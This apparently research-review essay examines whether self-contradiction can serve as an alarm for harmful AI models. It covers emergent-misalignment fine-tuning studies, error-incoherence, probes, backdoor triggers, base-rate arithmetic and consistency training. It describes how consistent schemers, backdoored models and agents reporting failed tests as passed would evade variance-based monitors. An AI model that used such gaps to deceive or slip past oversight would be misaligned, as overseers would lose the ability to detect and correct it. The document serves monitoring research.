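Even if contradictions did come before harm, an alarm based on them could fail in two ways. Harmless models contradict themselves too, and some harmful models are consistent. All four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A model gives the same correct dose however a nurse words the question | A model trained on reckless financial advice gives harmful answers and describes itself as misaligned |
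| Inconsistent | A forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain | A model trained on bad legal advice gives harmful answers and describes itself as aligned |

Both harmful examples come from *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026). They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked 150 times which it resembled more. To measure harm, they asked each copy 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

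| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

A monitor that compares a model's self-description with its behaviour would flag the last three models and miss the first three, which are about as harmful. A monitor that trusted self-descriptions would flag the first three and miss the last three. The models split the same way when the researchers showed each one its own answer beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time, and the insecure-code model only 14%.

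Self-description and behaviour can also change separately. When Weckauff and colleagues trained models to claim consciousness before the harmful fine-tuning, the models rated themselves as more misaligned, but their answers were hardly more harmful. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment.

Harmful fine-tuning makes some models less consistent. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models from four families answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, a model's repeated answers to the same question in the same role varied more than those of models fine-tuned on harmless data. The study compared different models after training had ended, so it does not show whether the instability came before the harm.

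### Harmless causes of inconsistency

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model can contradict itself when asked the same question twice. If it answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, two attempts will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A monitor that asks 20 such questions twice each has a 98% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

Random choice is only one of the harmless causes, and each has a follow-up test that should make the contradiction shrink or disappear:

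| Cause | Example | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | A model answers "yes" nine times and "no" once | Repeat both questions many times and compare the averages |
| Wording | An irrelevant remark about a phone battery changes a forecast | Reword the question and remove the remark |
| Weak ability | A model loses track of a long chain of contacts | Supply the missing step or ask an easier version |
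| Change of role or context | A model answers as a medieval physician | Ask it to drop the role, and give it the same information both times |

Some contradictions are even reasonable, like those of the author who believes every claim in a book but expects to find a mistake.

Weak ability probably explains many of the contradictions in small models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted the errors that Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters made on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied from one attempt to the next were much rarer in the larger models. A high inconsistency score in a small model may therefore mean only that the model doesn't know the answers.

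The follow-up tests can't clear a model completely, because a model that lied while playing a role might also stop lying when told to drop the role. *Model Incrimination* warns against the opposite mistake of wrongly calling a model misaligned, since even a worrying action, such as apparent sabotage, can come from confusion. It proposes investigating the cause first, and provides six simulated settings for practising this.

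### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They had models attempt each task about 30 times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error.

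On coding tasks, an attempt scores 1 for each test the code passes and 0 for each test it fails. If an agent fails a test in 2 attempts out of 10, its average score is 0.8 and its bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16. The total error is 0.20, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. An agent that fails the test every time has an error of 1 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

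The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, repairs to real software and questions about how a model would behave, for example if someone wanted to switch it off. On all of the tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. The longer half was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

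*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that comparison. A short argument may make only one or two of the answer options seem plausible, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of how the questions were written, regardless of the model.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as incoherent as smaller models or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that in Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. In their later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding and the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent.

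### Accidents and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If they are right, repeating a task in a safe copy of the environment would be a good way to find unreliable agents. If an agent deletes the wrong files in 3 of 30 trial runs, for example, testers can see the problem before anyone gives it real files.

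But by the same measure, the most feared kind of model would show little inconsistency. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to critics that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Its error-incoherence would be close to 0, so a monitor that treated variation as the warning sign would rate it as safer than a clumsy model.

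A high error-incoherence score doesn't rule out a wrong goal either. On a single pass-or-fail test, the score is always 1 minus the failure rate, so an agent that sabotages one run in a hundred scores 0.99, whether the sabotage is accidental or planned. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that the best strategy in many games is to randomize one's moves, which the measure would count as incoherence.

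Errors can also be systematic without any single goal behind them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that much of today's misbehaviour comes from a general push to appear successful, and attributes most of this to a jumble of motives that worked in training rather than to a coherent plan. An agent like that might report failed tests as passed every time. Its error-incoherence would then be low, even though it had no long-term scheme.

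The tasks limit what the results can show about hidden goals. Researchers need to know the right outcome to measure bias, so they used questions with an answer key, code with tests and safety questions with a preferred answer. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. They also believed that training had rewarded the right things on these tasks, the assumption most likely to fail where a model has learned a bad goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single number for incoherence can mix failures with different causes and remedies.

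Error-incoherence also differs from the contradictions a belief monitor would look for, because it compares the results of separate attempts. One of the co-authors has suggested calling it "cross-sample error-consistency". An agent could reach a different result on every attempt without contradicting itself within any of them, or it could contradict itself in the same way every time.

### Errors that never vary

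Tan and colleagues tested how a consistency-based detector performs on errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 further attempts. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, and in some cases they became slightly more common.

The researchers tested detectors on four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. One detector grouped repeated answers by meaning and measured how much they varied. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that changed between attempts, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, and the detector scores them as more likely to be wrong than an incorrect answer that never changes. Probes trained on similar questions did better on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs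 from 0.75 to 0.86.

When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a probe on another model's activations raised detection scores for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. These were factual mistakes rather than harmful acts, but a detector that relies on variation would have the same difficulty with harmful behaviour that never varies.

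Probes can also miss harmful models whose beliefs are consistent. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes designed to detect inner conflict largely missed models trained to treat harmful conduct as right.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

An alarm is less useful when harm is rare and when some harmful runs show no inconsistency. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agent runs are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. In the right-hand column below, half of the harmful runs show no inconsistency, so the catch rate falls to 45%.

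| | All harmful runs show inconsistency | Half of them show none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| False alarms | 495 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Total alarms | 585 | 540 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 8% |

The detector in the middle column would look far better in a typical experiment, but only because half of the runs there are harmful. With 5,000 harmful runs and 5,000 harmless ones, it would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real.

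When harm is rare, cutting false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real by more than catching the last few harmful cases does. If the detector flagged 0.5% of harmless runs instead of 5%, it would raise about 50 false alarms instead of 495, and the share of real alarms would rise from 15% to 65%. If it caught all 100 harmful runs but still flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the share would rise only to 17%.

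Serious misbehaviour may be much rarer than 1% in ordinary use. In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most serious alert. These figures include only what the monitor flagged, though OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ten million harmless runs would produce 500,000 false alarms.

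### Setting the alarm

A developer can learn little from an inconsistency score without knowing the model's usual range. A score of 0.30 is normal for a model that usually scores between 0.2 and 0.4, but high for one that usually stays below 0.1. The models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code, security and legal data never chose the misaligned description, but on other questions about themselves they scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment. Those scores are in the lower half of the 0 to 1 scale, but they are at least seven times the original model's score of 0.04.

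The baseline should also come from tasks of similar length. If errors become more incoherent as agents reason longer and take more actions, a threshold set on short tasks could flag many ordinary long ones.

The developer should keep any probe that contributes to the score frozen between the baseline and later measurements, to avoid the refitting problem that Jayabahu found. The developer should also check the probe against newly labelled examples from time to time.

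The threshold then depends on what happens after an alarm. If a response costs C and prevents harm that would cost M, it is worth making when

chance of harm × M > C, or chance of harm > C / M.

Suppose a missed case costs $5,000 and a person can review a run for $50. Review is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If halting the agent's work costs $2,000, a halt is worthwhile only when the chance is above 40%. Alarms that are real 15% or 8% of the time would justify a review but not an automatic halt. The chance of harm should exceed the threshold even for the least suspicious run that triggers the alarm, since an average of 15% can include many runs with a much lower chance.

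At these prices, reviewing the 585 alarms would cost $29,250 and prevent $450,000 of harm, if reviewers recognised every real case in time. Reviewing the alarms from the detector that misses consistent harm would cost $27,000 and prevent $225,000. That would still save more than it cost, but the detector would miss 55 harmful runs instead of 10. Review has to finish before the harm happens. If it takes an hour and the agent acts within a minute, software has to pause the agent first, and C should include the cost of that pause.

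To choose a threshold, a developer can score 1,000 harmless runs and set it so that only the ten highest scores trigger an alarm, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The developer should then check that rate on separate runs. Very low rates take far more data to measure. If one harmless run in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, a developer needs about 100,000 harmless runs to see ten.

### What the alarm adds to other detectors

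A developer will usually have behavioural tests and other monitors already, so the value of an inconsistency score depends on how many harmful cases it catches that those miss. Suppose the existing monitors catch 80 of 100 harmful runs. A score that catches 60, of which 56 are among those 80, adds only four. Another score that catches just 20 would add more if 15 of them were new. Dingeto's results are somewhat encouraging because combining a recognition score with a model's outputs worked better than either alone on two of the three altered models.

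Probes that detect misaligned reasoning directly are a strong alternative to inconsistency scores. In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) divided misaligned thinking into 18 indicators and trained linear probes to detect them in a model's activations. The probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on unfamiliar data covering five kinds of misbehaviour. They matched a strong language model used as a judge and raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations. To be useful alongside these methods, an inconsistency score would have to catch cases that both the probes and the judge miss, or do the same job with fewer resources.

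*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compares ways of predicting from a model's reasoning whether its final response will be unsafe, and inconsistency scores still need a similar comparison. A simple linear probe on the activations did significantly better than people, language models and text classifiers that read the written reasoning. Because the reasoning comes before the response, the probe gives some warning, though only within a single reply.

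In one artificial case, a probe can detect a problem before any harmful output. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. The researchers planted two triggers in the model. The first starts misaligned reasoning, and the second lets that reasoning produce a harmful answer. They trained probes on cases where the harmful answer appeared. The probes also detected the misaligned reasoning when only the first trigger was present and the answer looked normal.

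In *Ulterior Motives*, the signal was concentrated in the early steps of the reasoning, where a warning would be most useful. But the model was the size of GPT-2, and the researchers had planted the behaviour that the probes were meant to detect. The paper also doesn't compare beliefs, so it supports monitoring activations early more than checking for contradictions.

### Training away the signal

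Developers have good reasons to make models more consistent, but doing so can remove a warning sign of unsafe behaviour, whether or not it also fixes the behaviour. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of teaching models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. The aim was to reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

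The first method takes a model's answer to a plain request and trains the model to give the same answer when the request comes with a user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak. The second method trains the model so that its activations on the altered prompt match those on the plain one, over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching answers worked much better against jailbreaks. On one test, it reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, though it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. Consistency training reduced harm in these experiments because the model's original answers to the plain requests were safe. The researchers had selected the training examples to ensure this, and they warn that the method could otherwise make a model "consistently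 *unsafe*".

Suppose a refund agent recognises all 100 valid claims when asked neutrally but denies 30 of them when the company would rather keep the money. A monitor can find 30 contradictions. Training could bring the inconsistency score to zero by making the agent's replies to customers match its neutral answers, which would end the false denials. It could also do so by making the neutral answers match the denials, and then 30 customers would still lose their refunds.

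Contradictions can also disappear from a model's answers but persist inside the model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers to plain and altered prompts, its activations on the two kinds of prompt moved further apart. Consistent answers therefore don't guarantee consistent processing, though the larger distance doesn't prove that the model has conflicting beliefs, since activations carry many kinds of information. Training a model to match its activations would make comparing them less informative too. The researchers didn't test whether either kind of training made a monitor less effective.

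The closest evidence that training can hide this warning sign without removing the inconsistency comes from Luo and colleagues' guessing game. One kind of training removed most visible contradictions, but the model's secret choice kept changing almost as often as before.

Combining several answers has a similar effect without retraining. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the variance were 0.16 and the bias² were 0.04, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.04 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. The system would make fewer random mistakes, but its systematic ones would remain and be harder to find by looking for variation.

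A developer who trains for consistency should therefore save the earlier model, keep some consistency checks out of the training data and directly measure harmful behaviour before and after training. If the inconsistency score falls by 80% but harmful actions fall by only 10%, the old threshold no longer indicates the same risk of harm, and the developer has to set a new one using labelled runs from the new model.
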